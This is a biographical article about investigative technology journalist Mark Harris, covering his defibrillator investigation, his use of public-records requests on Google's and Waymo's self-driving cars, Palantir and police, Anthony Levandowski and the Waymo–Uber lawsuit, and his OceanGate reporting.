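# Mark Harris, investigative technology journalist

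## From consumer electronics to investigative reporting

Mark Harris is a British-born freelance journalist in Seattle who investigates technology companies. He has written about defibrillators, satellites, bionic eyes and the submersible that imploded on a dive to the *Titanic*. Some of his most consequential work concerns self-driving cars, and much of it rests on documents he obtained from state governments. They led him to the record of what he calls the world's first driving test of a self-driving car, and to Anthony Levandowski, an engineer whose start-up Google had bought without outsiders noticing. Levandowski later became the central figure in a lawsuit between Waymo and the ride-hailing company Uber. Harris also discovered that Levandowski had founded a religious organisation devoted to artificial intelligence.

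Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009. On 13 December 2016 the project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, so Harris's earlier stories are about Google's cars and his later ones about Waymo's. He began reading the project's paperwork while it was still a test programme. By March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Waymo*, Waymo was selling 500,000 driverless rides a week in ten American metropolitan areas.

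Harris has a common name, and he has recently published as Mark Ellis Harris. His British publisher, Pan Macmillan, uses the longer name in a biography that includes the same MIT fellowship, awards and monkey-powered robots as the biographies under the shorter one.

### Gadgets and consumer advice

Harris graduated in physics from the University of York in 1991. He had always wanted to write, and soon afterwards he found work in the technology section of *Which?*, the British counterpart of the American *Consumer Reports*. Computers and other electronics were becoming common in homes, and he wrote about them for people deciding what to buy.

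He came to think that this kind of journalism was too close to business and consumer writing. He told Knight Science Journalism, the MIT programme that later gave him a fellowship, that technology coverage could be "a little more grown up". His model was science journalism, which he saw as less willing to take things at face value. As a freelancer, though, he was writing about 200 stories a year, a pace that leaves little time to check companies' claims. He told MuckRock, a US nonprofit that helps people file and track requests for government documents, that he mostly covered gadgets, hardware and new iPhones in those years and got "a bit bored".

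### The defibrillator investigation

Harris changed direction because of a press release he came across online in about 2011. It was from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices, and concerned automated external defibrillators, the boxes on the walls of airports and shopping malls that let a bystander give an electric shock to someone in sudden cardiac arrest. Manufacturers had recalled large numbers of them, and the FDA described the problems as systemic.

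The agency kept a database of reports on failed devices. Harris went through the reports and used what he calls "fairly rudimentary data analysis" to work out how and why the machines were failing. He traced some failures to bad design and others to companies that had not bothered to update their software or hardware. In a few cases, he considered the conduct close to negligent. His article, *A shocking truth* (2012), appeared in the March issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

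In ventricular fibrillation the heart twitches without pumping, and a victim who gets no shock within four to six minutes will usually die. Manufacturers had therefore made defibrillators simple enough for a sixth-grader to use. The Engineering Ethics Blog (2012), which summarised the article that summer, put American deaths from sudden cardiac arrest at about 300,000 a year, of which working defibrillators, properly used, might prevent as many as 40,000. In Seattle, which keeps a register of public defibrillators and trains residents to use them, up to 45 percent of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses. The national figure is 4 percent, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of case.

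A defibrillator may hang on a wall for years and must work the first time anyone needs it, but the rules did little to ensure that it would. A manufacturer could skip the usual tests for medical equipment by declaring a new model "substantially equivalent" to defibrillators already on sale. At least one company had a "fix-on-fail" policy. When a design fault kept recurring, it repaired each unit that broke but didn't warn the owners of the others. The FDA had found that in more than 90 percent of failures, nobody had investigated enough to identify the cause. Routine tests revealed most failures, but 750 of the reports filed between 2005 and 2009 followed a death.

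That last number is easy to misread, because anyone who needs a defibrillator is already dying, and a failure followed by a death does not prove that a working machine would have saved the patient. A count of reports also does not give a failure rate, which requires knowing how many devices are in use. The 90 percent figure is arguably more damaging, because a manufacturer that never finds out why one unit failed cannot know whether the rest have the same fault.

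Harris also covered manufacturers' objections to a change the FDA was considering, which would move defibrillators into a stricter regulatory class. They warned that this would double or triple the time needed to develop a new device and raise prices, which were already around $2,000. The objection has some force, because defibrillators can't save lives if nobody can afford them. The Engineering Ethics Blog acknowledged this and suggested borrowing from fire codes, which make building owners responsible for having extinguishers and maintaining them.

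Harris put this story together by reading and counting reports held by the FDA, without a leak or an inside source. He has said that the story got him thinking about databases. Years later, a search of California's corporate filings similarly led him to Levandowski's church.

### A year at MIT

The defibrillator story helped him win a Knight Science Journalism Fellowship for 2013–14. The fellowship brings reporters to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they set aside their jobs and take courses for an academic year. Harris was used to filing four stories a week, and the fellowship gave him a chance to slow down.

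David Mindell's course on human-centred automation, which looks at automatic machines together with the people who operate them, mattered most to his later work. Harris took it alongside fighter pilots, NASA engineers and designers of self-driving cars, and he credits it with giving him "a different way of thinking about how we use and interact with technology". This approach suits reporting on self-driving cars. The test vehicles of those years carried a person who could take over from the software, and a reporter trained to think about that person will ask how often they had to step in and what happened when they did, which a demonstration ride tends not to show.

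Harris also did research in Harvard's archives for Rosetta Elkin's course there on botanical technologies. He found historical notes on the Wardian case, a small portable greenhouse that colonists used to ship crops and their soil to the places they settled.

Harris learned as much from the other fellows. Several of them used public-records requests in their reporting, and he decided he could do the same. When the fellowship ended in 2014, he set out to make these requests a regular part of his work.

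A public-records request is a written demand that a government agency release documents it holds. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) obliges federal agencies to respond. States have their own laws covering state and local bodies such as motor-vehicle departments, police forces and city governments, and reporters often use "FOIA" to refer to all of these laws. Filing a request is free, but an agency may withhold some kinds of material and charge for what it releases. Harris at first ignored any reply that asked him for money.

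Private companies have no such duty to answer. But a company that wants a licence or permit has to write to the agency that grants it, and a reporter can then request those letters from the agency's files. The FDA database, by contrast, held what the agency had already chosen to publish. Requests can also help a freelancer learn about companies whose press offices may never call back.

Harris ran into the limits of this method when he investigated Palantir, a data-analysis company that works with the police. MuckRock had made him its first Thiel Fellow, and he used its software to send similar requests to many law-enforcement agencies. Many never replied, at a rate he found "quite distressing", but he had expected this and had sent enough requests to get a story anyway. Still, such a story describes the agencies that answered, which may differ from those that did not.

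### Outlets and awards

Harris has stayed a freelancer and has written for many publications. *IEEE Spectrum*, which ran the defibrillator investigation in 2012, listed him as a contributing editor in its September 2019 issue. He has also written regularly for *The Guardian*, as well as for *The Economist*, *The Sunday Times* and *New Scientist*.

*Backchannel*, an online technology magazine that later became part of *Wired*, published much of his reporting on Levandowski. One of his records requests for that reporting contributed to Waymo's 2017 lawsuit against Uber, though his biography at the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing (CASW) says the request triggered the suit.

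For *MIT Technology Review*, Harris examined a claim by Ring, a maker of video doorbells, that its products slash crime, and found the evidence flimsy. That article appeared in October 2018, and the next month he reported on Ford's plan to put thousands of self-driving cars on the road in 2021. In November 2019 he wrote about ships in Shanghai, the world's busiest port, where someone, possibly sand thieves or the Chinese state, was using a sophisticated electronic warfare system.

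Soon after the fellowship, Harris won his best-known prize, a 2015 Kavli Science Journalism Award (gold) from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), for *How a Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing*. The story is about how much damage one hostile participant could do to crowdsourcing, in which a task is split among many people, usually over the internet. Harris has said that spending time with the other fellows renewed his resolve to take on such investigations.

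In 2019 he won the Michael A. Dornheim Award for aerospace reporting from the National Press Club in Washington. The club cited his work on the aerospace industry, particularly satellites, rather than a specific article, and its judges called that work "superbly documented and researched". His satellite stories from the period include reports on illegal launches and a March 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review* about the danger that very large fleets of satellites pose to everything else in orbit. He has also won an award for investigative and technology reporting from SABEW, an association of business journalists, and held a McGraw fellowship in business journalism.

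### Implants, oceans and OceanGate

In 2022 Harris returned to medical devices, discussing Second Sight Medical Devices on the radio programme *Science Friday*. The company had sold an implant that gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision, then stopped supporting those patients as it ran into trouble. As with the defibrillators, the harm came years after the sale, when the buyer still depended on the manufacturer. Patients with an unsupported implant have a much harder choice than building owners, who can at least replace a faulty defibrillator.

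He has also moved towards reporting on the environment. Future Earth, an international sustainability research network, lists him as senior editor of *Anthropocene* magazine. He wrote for the science magazine *Nautilus* in April 2023 about the difficulty of making a business out of the carbon that wetlands store, and in March 2024 about how illegal fishing ships hide and how conservationists find them.

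Harris's largest recent project began in 2015, when Stockton Rush, the founder and chief executive of OceanGate, took him down in one of the company's prototype submersibles. Rush wanted to take paying passengers into the deep ocean, and he later built a vessel called *Titan* out of carbon fibre, against the advice of experts. In June 2023 *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

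Harris published his investigation of OceanGate in *Wired* in June 2024. According to an earlier biography from Pan Macmillan, the feature became the most-read article on the magazine's site. The publisher also reports that he has tens of thousands of the company's internal emails, documents and photographs, and that he has interviewed engineers and company insiders. He could therefore work from the company's own papers, whereas in much of his reporting on cars he had to rely on what companies had sent to regulators.

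Harris has expanded the investigation into his first book, *Deep End: OceanGate and the Race to the Bottom of the Sea*. Pan Macmillan and the advance-copy service NetGalley both list its publication date as 26 January 2027. According to its publishers, the book argues that Rush put saving money ahead of safety and that the disaster was preventable.

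## Google's driving test and the use of public records

After leaving MIT in 2014, Harris talked with an editor about a new way to cover Google's self-driving cars. He told Knight Science Journalism that September that he had decided to "sidestep Google's secretive PR machine" and approach the officials Google must have dealt with to get its cars onto public roads. He partly credited Stephen Engelberg of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, whose talk to the MIT fellows had shown him a more methodical way of reporting.

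Harris wrote eight or ten requests from template letters he found online, adjusting the wording to each state's law. Finding the right agency or department was harder than writing the letters. Every agency answered, the quickest in about two weeks and the slowest in about six, and one official highlighted files that he thought were interesting. A few agencies said they had no matching documents. Harris suspected that some of them did, and that he had worded his requests too vaguely or too narrowly. He had no budget for fees, and he advises others in that position to say so at the start.

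Harris's requests also went beyond motor-vehicle departments. In July 2014 he reported in *The Guardian* on a restricted FBI paper about driverless cars. The bureau's Directorate of Intelligence, which wrote the paper, expected the cars to improve road safety but warned that criminals could use them as "lethal weapons". *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'*, in IBTimes UK, said the concern was tasks that need both hands or take a driver's eyes off the road, such as shooting from the car. *FBI warns Google's driverless cars could be used for terrorism*, in The Week, took the warning to mean car bombs and added that the FBI expected the cars to make suspects easier to tail. All of this was speculation about future crimes, and the story is mainly of interest because it shows that the FBI was already thinking about them.

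### The Las Vegas test

Google's car, a Toyota Prius, passed its driving test in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012, and Nevada officials announced the result almost immediately. Harris requested the driving log and the emails about the test. In September 2014, he reported in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions, and that its engineers had taken control of the car twice.

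Google had mapped the area beforehand and picked a 22 km (about 14-mile) route, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted. Chris Urmson, who later headed the project, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, ready to take over, with Anthony Levandowski next to him. Two examiners rode in the back: Bruce Breslow, then head of the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who ran testing and licensing. They recorded which kinds of situations the car faced and whether, in each, it drove entirely by itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed him full control.

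The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It handled four-way stops around the Strip and the convention centre, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway. Breslow called it "extra cautious" at crosswalks and "perhaps overly cautious" as it approached some traffic lights. When a bicycle weaved in front of it, the car backed off and then passed safely. It also correctly anticipated a pedestrian running across the street.

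When Google's car came to a road partly blocked by construction, it went in and out of autonomous mode before stopping, and Urmson had to take over. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns, but she did not record the circumstances.

The examiners marked roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads, school zones and shopping centres as untested. Google had told the DMV in advance that its policy was for a human to drive over railway crossings without signals, and that roundabouts were difficult because many drivers don't know the rules. Breslow was sympathetic, writing to colleagues that they "can't fail an applicant" over a traffic circle if the applicant says the car cannot yet manage one. Yet Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and had coped well with rain in California. It had warned that they did not drive in snow,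 ice or dense fog, which are all unlikely in Las Vegas in May.

The Prius drove for officials again in Carson City, and a DMV committee then approved the country's first licence for testing a self-driving car. On 4 May the car got its special gold-on-red plates, numbered AU-001. Google made little use of them because it did most of its later testing in California, and when the Nevada licence expired in May 2013, it did not renew it for at least eight months. During the application, an official had also noticed that the car's ownership papers were not in Google's name, which Harris later reported in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car* for IEEE Spectrum.

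The test was not a sham, since Google had told the DMV about the car's limits. The licence was for testing with a person ready to take over, so the examiners did not have to decide whether the car could safely drive alone. But someone who heard only that the car had passed would have assumed that the state set the test, as it does for a teenager, and that the car drove the whole way.

Even a stricter examiner could not have learned from one drive that the car was safe. Americans report about 0.3 property-damage crashes per 100,000 miles driven, according to federal figures in Quartz's *Google's driverless cars have been involved in three car accidents*, from May 2015. At that rate, the chance of a crash over 14 miles is roughly one in 24,000. A car that crashed a hundred times as often would still almost certainly finish the route without hitting anything. Short driving tests work for people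 because examiners can assume that someone who stops for pedestrians and merges onto a freeway will probably also work out what to do at a half-closed road, which the Prius failed to do.

### Google's letters to California

California was writing its own rules while Harris was sending his requests. He reported in *The Guardian* on a 2014 letter to state officials from Ron Medford, safety director of Google's self-driving project. Medford proposed that regulators certifying the cars accept computer simulations in place of tests on private tracks or closed public roads. He called simulations "actually more valuable" because manufacturers could test their software under far more conditions and stresses than a track allows.

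Medford was right about the numbers, since the Las Vegas drive included one partly blocked road and a simulator could generate thousands. But a simulated car meets only the situations its programmers think to include, and these programmers would have worked for the company seeking approval. The state would have needed a way to check that Google's simulated streets resembled real ones.

Medford also objected to what companies would have to report. In August 2014 Harris described this lobbying in *Quartz*, and Jalopnik's *Google Wanted To Keep Secrets About Its Self-Driving Cars* summarised the letter he had obtained. Google wanted to report accidents only if the software was driving at the time. Its cars had covered more than 700,000 miles in California, and their worst accident was a fender bender that happened while a human was driving. Harris pointed out in his opening lines, which Erripis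 (2014) reposted in *The secrets Google wanted to keep about its self-driving cars*, that the public might never have heard of that accident under Google's version of the rules.

Volkswagen made the same proposal and also wanted to exclude minor bumps by setting a minimum damage value. Quartz later reported that the DMV rejected both ideas. If only crashes in autonomous mode counted, a car could hand back control an instant before a collision and the crash would not be included. The department also wanted to find out whether self-driving cars have more accidents through no fault of their own, for example because they make other drivers nervous.

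Google fought hardest over disengagements, which occur when a self-driving car hands control to its human driver or the driver takes it. Medford wanted the DMV to delete the section that required companies to report them. He wrote that most disengagements during testing happened for "benign reasons", and that the number could rise simply because engineers were adding features. If the public saw each one as a failure, he argued, test drivers might feel pressure to have fewer. He added that the DMV lacked the engineering expertise to interpret the data, and that publishing it could do Google great financial harm. Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV* described a narrower request, for an exemption when the handover went as expected. Chrysler, General Motors, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned parts of the reporting rules.

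The DMV kept the requirement despite the argument about test drivers. That argument was worth answering, because a driver who puts off intervening to improve the statistics puts other people at risk.

Knight Science Journalism asked Harris whether California and Nevada, the first states to admit the cars, were giving Google a pass, and he answered "Absolutely". He said they had "rolled out the red carpet" in the hope of economic benefits, and that Nevada in particular had accepted a lot of Google's input when it wrote its regulations. His documents support this better for Nevada than for California. In Nevada, Breslow let Google choose the test route and excused what the car couldn't do, and the state got little testing in return. California's DMV heard Google's objections and rejected the ones about accidents and disengagements. It also had not conceded on simulation by the time the interview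 was published.

The disengagement reports were useful at first. Google's first one showed that its cars would have had 13 accidents if test drivers had not taken control, and would have been at fault in 10 of them, according to *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016). Accident reports would not have shown this, since the accidents never happened. But Brad Templeton, who writes about robotic cars, explained in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* that each company had come up with its own definition of a reportable disengagement, which made the totals hard to compare and almost meaningless.

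The DMV abolished the reports in new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and total miles (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). They must also report crashes, even once they hold a permit for commercial service. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo's robotaxis from California freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The cars had been driving through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving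 cars*, 2026).

### Short requests to many agencies

Harris told MuckRock in October 2017 that he filed public records requests whenever he had a quiet spell between stories. He often started from a press release. If a company announced that it was doing something in a particular place, he asked the local agencies for their correspondence with it. The correspondence was usually polite and contained nothing newsworthy, but occasionally it gave him a lead.

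Harris recommends short requests. A long one is likely to land in an agency's queue for complex cases, where it can sit for months, whereas a short one gets an answer and the reporter can then send a better-worded follow-up. He tells beginners to file with several agencies at once and not to feel guilty about it, since answering is the agencies' job. He also suggests starting with small agencies, which respond more often than large ones and are more helpful. Some have so little experience of records requests that they don't realise how much they can share. For the same reason, he likes start-ups and other subjects that few reporters are covering.

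Harris seldom appeals when an agency refuses a request. In his experience an agency is either willing to help or it isn't, and a lone freelancer cannot spend weeks on one request without knowing what it will produce. This makes sense for him, but it also means an agency can usually make him drop a request by refusing it.

Harris prefers to get documents before he interviews anyone. Officials who know that a reporter has their records have a reason to talk, if only to explain them. With people outside the agency, he may hint at what he has found, which can make him seem better informed than he is "without lying to people". He admits that how long he waits for more documents before starting interviews depends on deadlines and judgement.

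### Palantir and the police

Harris requested records much more widely for his investigation of Palantir. MuckRock had created its Thiel Fellowship to pay for reporting on the work of Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. MuckRock offered 250 requests, worth $1,000, and the technology site Motherboard added $1,000 for fees and other costs. The sponsors had therefore picked the target before anyone found a story, but MuckRock publishes its users' requests and the replies, so readers can check what Harris received.

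His 5,000-word article, published in August 2017, drew on dozens of public records requests to describe Palantir's move from intelligence agencies to local police departments. According to MuckRock, the problems he found included spiralling prices and worries about data security that went unanswered for weeks. Harris also warned that the software was creating "a Facebook of crime" that was largely unaccountable to the people it tracked.

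The published correspondence shows how police departments handled the requests behind the non-response rate he found so distressing. In November 2016 he asked the New York police for their Palantir contracts and any assessments of the software. The log of that request, Harris's *Palantir Technologies reports and documents* (2016), contains about two dozen reminders and no reply. Detroit police rejected his 2017 request. Dallas police searched their files in response to a similar request and reported that they had nothing. In San Francisco, the police department's online portal treated a reminder about his request as a new request, and he never received any files.

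Police in Washington, DC, also told Harris that they had found no records. However, the log of that request includes an internal email in which a records specialist wrote that a lieutenant had located a one-page document. The Los Angeles police sent a partial response to another request, which Harris read as a denial that they had ever had a contract with Palantir. He replied with a budget proposal in which their own chief asked for $3.3 million to meet a "contractual commitment with Palantir". This was one of his few appeals, and the log shows no answer.

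Burbank, a much smaller city, fits his advice about small agencies. Its police department answered his request with the contracts and mentioned that it had not paid anything.

In early 2017, Harris also asked the city of Long Beach for any emails to or from Palantir since 2010 that contained words such as "failure", "breach", "overcharged" or "disappointed" (Harris, 2017, *Palantir emails*). The city confused this with an earlier request, gave itself an extension and eventually released some records. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, given the same list of words, found 15,721 matching emails. Harris asked whether it would review them or withhold them all, and the log ends there. A search like this is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how common they were, because it leaves out emails from satisfied customers.

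### When agencies and companies refuse

Harris's success with Google in 2014 was unusual even for him. He told Knight Science Journalism at the time that he had tried three or four similar bursts of records requests on other subjects, and that they had produced little.

California's DMV required reports of every self-driving car crash but refused to give them to *Quartz*, citing a law that keeps reports of traffic injuries and deaths confidential. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told *Quartz* that applying this law to self-driving cars was "a tenuous stretch". The DMV reversed its decision in June 2015 and released reports on six accidents, with the drivers' names blacked out.

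A company can also go to court to block the release of records. In October 2021, someone whose name has not become public asked the DMV for Waymo's application to run a driverless service and the company's answers to the department's questions. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets, and Waymo blacked out a great deal, including some of the DMV's questions. When the requester objected, the DMV told Waymo it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued the department in January 2022.

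According to Government Technology's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, Waymo wanted to withhold its plans for emergencies, its descriptions of crashes and the limits on how its cars handled San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. It argued that releasing this information would discourage companies from investing in self-driving cars in California. A description of a crash on a public street seems harder to justify as a trade secret than a technical account of how a car handles a steep hill, which competitors could well learn from.

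On 22 February, the court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, which blocks release of the data only until the court decides the case. The Next Web's *Court allows Waymo to keep 'incident' data under wraps* (2022) presented this as a ruling that the company could keep the data secret, but a later ruling could still have gone the other way. As the lawyer Dana Finberg explains in *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*, Waymo had given detailed reasons for each kind of redaction, and the court saw no evidence that secrecy would hide fraud or cause injustice.

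The requester never tried to join the case, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described as a key factor in the outcome. The judge therefore heard Waymo's explanation of why the material was sensitive but nothing from the requester. Contesting that explanation would probably have meant hiring a lawyer, which is difficult for a freelancer who has no budget for copying fees.

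## Levandowski's companies and the Waymo lawsuit

In April 2012, a Nevada official was puzzled by the ownership papers for one of three 2008 Toyota Priuses that Google wanted to license for testing. The papers named a company called 510 Systems and a Suzanna Musick. When the official asked about this, Levandowski replied that Google "purchased the company six months ago" and that Musick "is/was their CEO".

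Google had never announced the purchase. Harris told MuckRock that discovering it gave him his first insight into Levandowski, and he followed the engineer's career for years.

### 510 Systems

Levandowski studied engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2005, aged 25, he entered a self-driving motorcycle called Ghostrider in the Grand Challenge, an autonomous vehicle contest sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ghostrider could balance and right itself after a fall, but it got no further than the semifinals. A Stanford team led by computer scientist Sebastian Thrun won the contest. Levandowski later founded 510 Systems with two Berkeley colleagues, Andrew Schultz and Pierre-Yves Droz, and in 2007 he began working on Google's maps.

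Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in November 2014 that 510 Systems had largely built both Google's Street View cameras and its first self-driving cars. For Street View, the company designed a circuit board that combined camera images with data from GPS and motion sensors to record where each picture was taken. Topcon, a GPS company, manufactured the cameras and sold them to Google. Bryon Majusiak, one of 510's first employees, told Harris that Google was their only customer for a year and a half.

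The car began as a television stunt in early 2008, when the Discovery Channel asked Levandowski for a vehicle that could deliver a pizza by itself. His engineers worked out which electronic signals controlled a Prius and imitated them, and within weeks they had a car they called Pribot. They mapped the route in advance with a laser scanner on another car. Police escorted Pribot along about 8 km of cleared road, from the San Francisco waterfront over the Bay Bridge to Treasure Island. It crossed the bridge without trouble but then scraped a wall on an exit ramp because, according to Majusiak, nobody had thought to program in the car's size.

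Within months, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave Thrun and Levandowski the money to start a driverless car project. 510 Systems handled most of the hardware and Google wrote the software. When Google offered to buy the start-up, its roughly 40 employees were about evenly divided over whether to sell or stay independent. The sale went through in October 2011, and Google made some employees sign agreements not to discuss the fact that it had happened.

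Google's official history of the project credited Thrun's leadership and left out 510 Systems. John Markoff of *The New York Times*, who discovered the project in 2010, rode in one of 510's Priuses and heard that the project was all Thrun's idea. Harris speculated that Google may have found a prize-winning professor more credible than a runner-up, and that it may also have wanted to avoid questions about testing a start-up's cars on public roads.

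The purchase is beyond doubt, because Levandowski confirmed it in writing to a state official. Credit for the car is harder to assign. Harris relied mostly on Majusiak and an unnamed former colleague, who had reason to be proud of 510's work. Harris's article credits Thrun's team with the software, which was a large part of the achievement. Pribot could not predict what pedestrians would do, but the Prius in Las Vegas correctly predicted that one would run across the street. Harris therefore overstated the case when he told MuckRock that Google "didn't invent the self-driving car, it just bought the expertise".

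### Otto's truck in Nevada

Levandowski resigned from Google in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, with Lior Ron, another Google veteran. Otto launched that May with a video of a truck driving along Interstate 80 in Nevada with nobody at the wheel. Harris realised from the video that the company had not gone through the state's approval process, and the records he requested confirmed it.

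Nevada required a permit application, proof of 10,000 miles of testing, a $5 million bond, red licence plates and two qualified drivers in the front seats, according to CDLLife, a trucking site that summarised his story. The DMV warned Otto before the drive that it would break these rules. Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car partner skirted state rules to get noticed* (2016) reported that Otto went ahead because it thought the month or so needed to comply was too long. One official called the drive "illegal" and threatened to shut down the department's self-driving programme.

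The state could do little else because its regulations contained no penalties for breaking them. Levandowski had helped shape those regulations while he was at Google.

Otto argued that this had not been a test of full autonomy, since an engineer in the back was monitoring the truck. Ryan Calo, who teaches robotics law at the University of Washington, doubted that monitoring counts when nobody is in the driver's seat. He said that Google and Tesla kept a person behind the wheel, and that custom often influences the law. Bryant Walker Smith, the South Carolina law professor, pointed out that if the self-driving rules did not apply, the ordinary ones did. An engineer using a laptop might then be breaking distracted-driving law, and the highway patrol could easily decide that a big rig with nobody at the wheel was reckless. Otto's argument was also hard to reconcile with its video, which was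 impressive only because the truck seemed not to need a driver.

The story ran in *Backchannel* in November 2016 as *How Otto defied Nevada and scored a $680 million payout from Uber*. The headline implies that the stunt won Otto its sale to Uber that August, and Engadget also thought the gamble had paid off. But Harris later reported that Uber was already negotiating to buy Otto in February, three months before the video came out, so the video can't have started the deal, though it may have helped to close it.

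### Waymo's request to Nevada

Uber was interested in Otto in large part because of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. It fires a laser pulse, times the reflection and multiplies half the delay by the speed of light, because the pulse travels out and back. A pulse that bounces off a cyclist 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second. Millions of these measurements in different directions make up a three-dimensional picture of the street. Much of the engineering involves positioning the lasers and detectors on their circuit boards, and Waymo treated those details as trade secrets.

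In its *Complaint* (2017) against Uber and Otto, Waymo said it began looking into the departure of its engineers in the summer of 2016. It alleged that Levandowski, while still an employee, downloaded more than 14,000 files from a restricted design server on 11 December 2015. The files totalled 9.7 gigabytes, of which about 2 concerned lidar. Waymo also alleged that three days later he attached a memory card to the laptop for about eight hours, and that he reformatted the laptop on 18 December.

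On 13 December 2016, one of Waymo's suppliers copied a Waymo employee on an email titled "OTTO FILES". An attached drawing showed a lidar circuit board that Waymo found strikingly similar to its own latest design, which was among the files Levandowski had allegedly taken.

Waymo now wanted confirmation that Uber was using its designs. On 3 February 2017 it sent a public-records request to Nevada's DMV and the Governor's Office of Economic Development, and it received the documents six days later. In one, written less than a month after the sale to Uber, Otto told the state that it had "developed in house and/or currently deployed" a custom-built lidar with 64 lasers. At the time, Uber was refusing to say publicly who supplied its lidar. Waymo called Otto's statement "the final piece of the puzzle" and sued on 23 February.

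The important detail was that Otto had built its own lidar. The number of lasers proved little, since Uber had been using a 64-laser lidar that anyone could buy from Velodyne. The wording "and/or" left open whether Otto's device was on any vehicle yet, so Waymo went further than the phrase supported in treating it as proof that Uber and Otto were using the device.

Some accounts date these events a year too early because Waymo's original complaint put both February dates in 2016. KQED repeated the mistake in its timeline. Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017), dated 10 March, corrected the year. February 2016 was impossible because Uber did not announce that it was buying Otto until that August.

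### Harris's part in the lawsuit

When Harris learned that Waymo had used a records request, he filed his own to find out what it had asked for. He told MuckRock that "their records request was for my records". By his account, Waymo had asked Nevada for documents he already had. His files already included the passage about the lidar, but he had not known that it mattered.

According to his CASW biography, Harris's request "triggered" the lawsuit. The timing gives this some support, since Waymo sued two weeks after the documents arrived. The Nevada document was also Otto's own statement to a government agency, which is harder to explain away than a drawing in a supplier's email.

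But Waymo already had much of its case. It had found the alleged download before it wrote to Nevada, and it had sought arbitration against Levandowski in the autumn of 2016, according to WonderHowTo's *Drama Amongst the Driverless*. Waymo's announcement of the suit, *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber*, described the email and the 14,000 files but did not mention the Nevada records. The press followed Waymo's account, as in the headline of Korosec's *A Stray Email Caused Google's Waymo to Sue Uber and Otto* (2017).

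It is therefore too strong to say that Harris's reporting "triggered" the lawsuit, since Waymo was pursuing Levandowski anyway. The Nevada records mattered more to the case against Uber, where Waymo needed evidence that its designs were in use and had little besides the email. Waymo had dealt with the same Nevada department since 2012, so it might have thought of asking for the records without Harris. Waymo did not mention him in its account of the request, so the link depends on what he says he found when he obtained the request. If he is right that Waymo asked for his records, his reporting showed the company where to look.

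### Stories from the court filings

The lawsuit gave Harris a new source of documents. He told MuckRock that he got good stories by searching the filings for anything misfiled or poorly redacted and connecting it with what he already knew.

On 14 April 2017, Waymo's lawyers questioned Levandowski under oath for six hours, and he invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 400 times. The two companies' lawyers then blacked out much of the 184-page transcript to protect commercial secrets, but they overlooked its index, which was made before the redactions and listed words with the places where they occurred. Harris wrote in *Waymo vs. Uber* that he had used the index to recover almost every hidden word.

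Harris found that the supplier behind the stray email was Gorilla Circuits, though he dated the email to 2015 instead of 2016. He also uncovered the name of Spider, an Uber lidar older than the company's current model, Fuji. Waymo believed Spider was essentially a copy of its own device.

The questions went back to 510 Systems. Waymo's lawyer, David Perlson, said that Google had worried about a conflict of interest when it discovered Levandowski's involvement with the start-up, and accused him of using Street View code to calibrate 510's lidar. Perlson also accused him of founding another company, Odin Wave, and feeding it confidential technology. In 2013 a supplier had called Google because an order from Odin Wave looked so much like Google's own parts. Levandowski's refusal to answer does not make the accusations true, and the transcript gave Harris evidence only of what Waymo suspected.

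Harris's IEEE Spectrum article *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* put a figure on the cost of the project's work from 2009 to 2015, which Google had never disclosed. The figure came from a transcript of testimony by Shawn Bananzadeh, a Waymo financial analyst. Lawyers had removed the sums of money but missed one in a question from Uber's side, 9to5Google reported. The question concerned a "cost estimate for Trade Secret 90", so the figure may have been affected by how Waymo was valuing its claim.

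Harris also used the filings to work out what Uber actually paid for Otto. The reported price was $680 million. Waymo argued that this "remarkable sum" for a company with few assets and no marketable product was evidence that Uber was buying stolen secrets. Uber replied that it had bought talent and paid in incentive stock.

Harris's IEEE Spectrum article *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* drew on the testimony of Cameron Poetzscher, an Uber executive, who said that Uber had paid $100,000 in cash and promised about 12 million shares if Otto met certain milestones. Those shares were 0.8 percent of Uber's roughly 1.5 billion, worth about $566 million at its 2016 valuation. Levandowski's portion was 5.31 million shares, but Uber fired him in May 2017 for not cooperating with its investigation, before any of them had vested. The remaining 6.69 million were worth about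 $221 million at $33 each, the price in the Japanese firm SoftBank's proposed investment.

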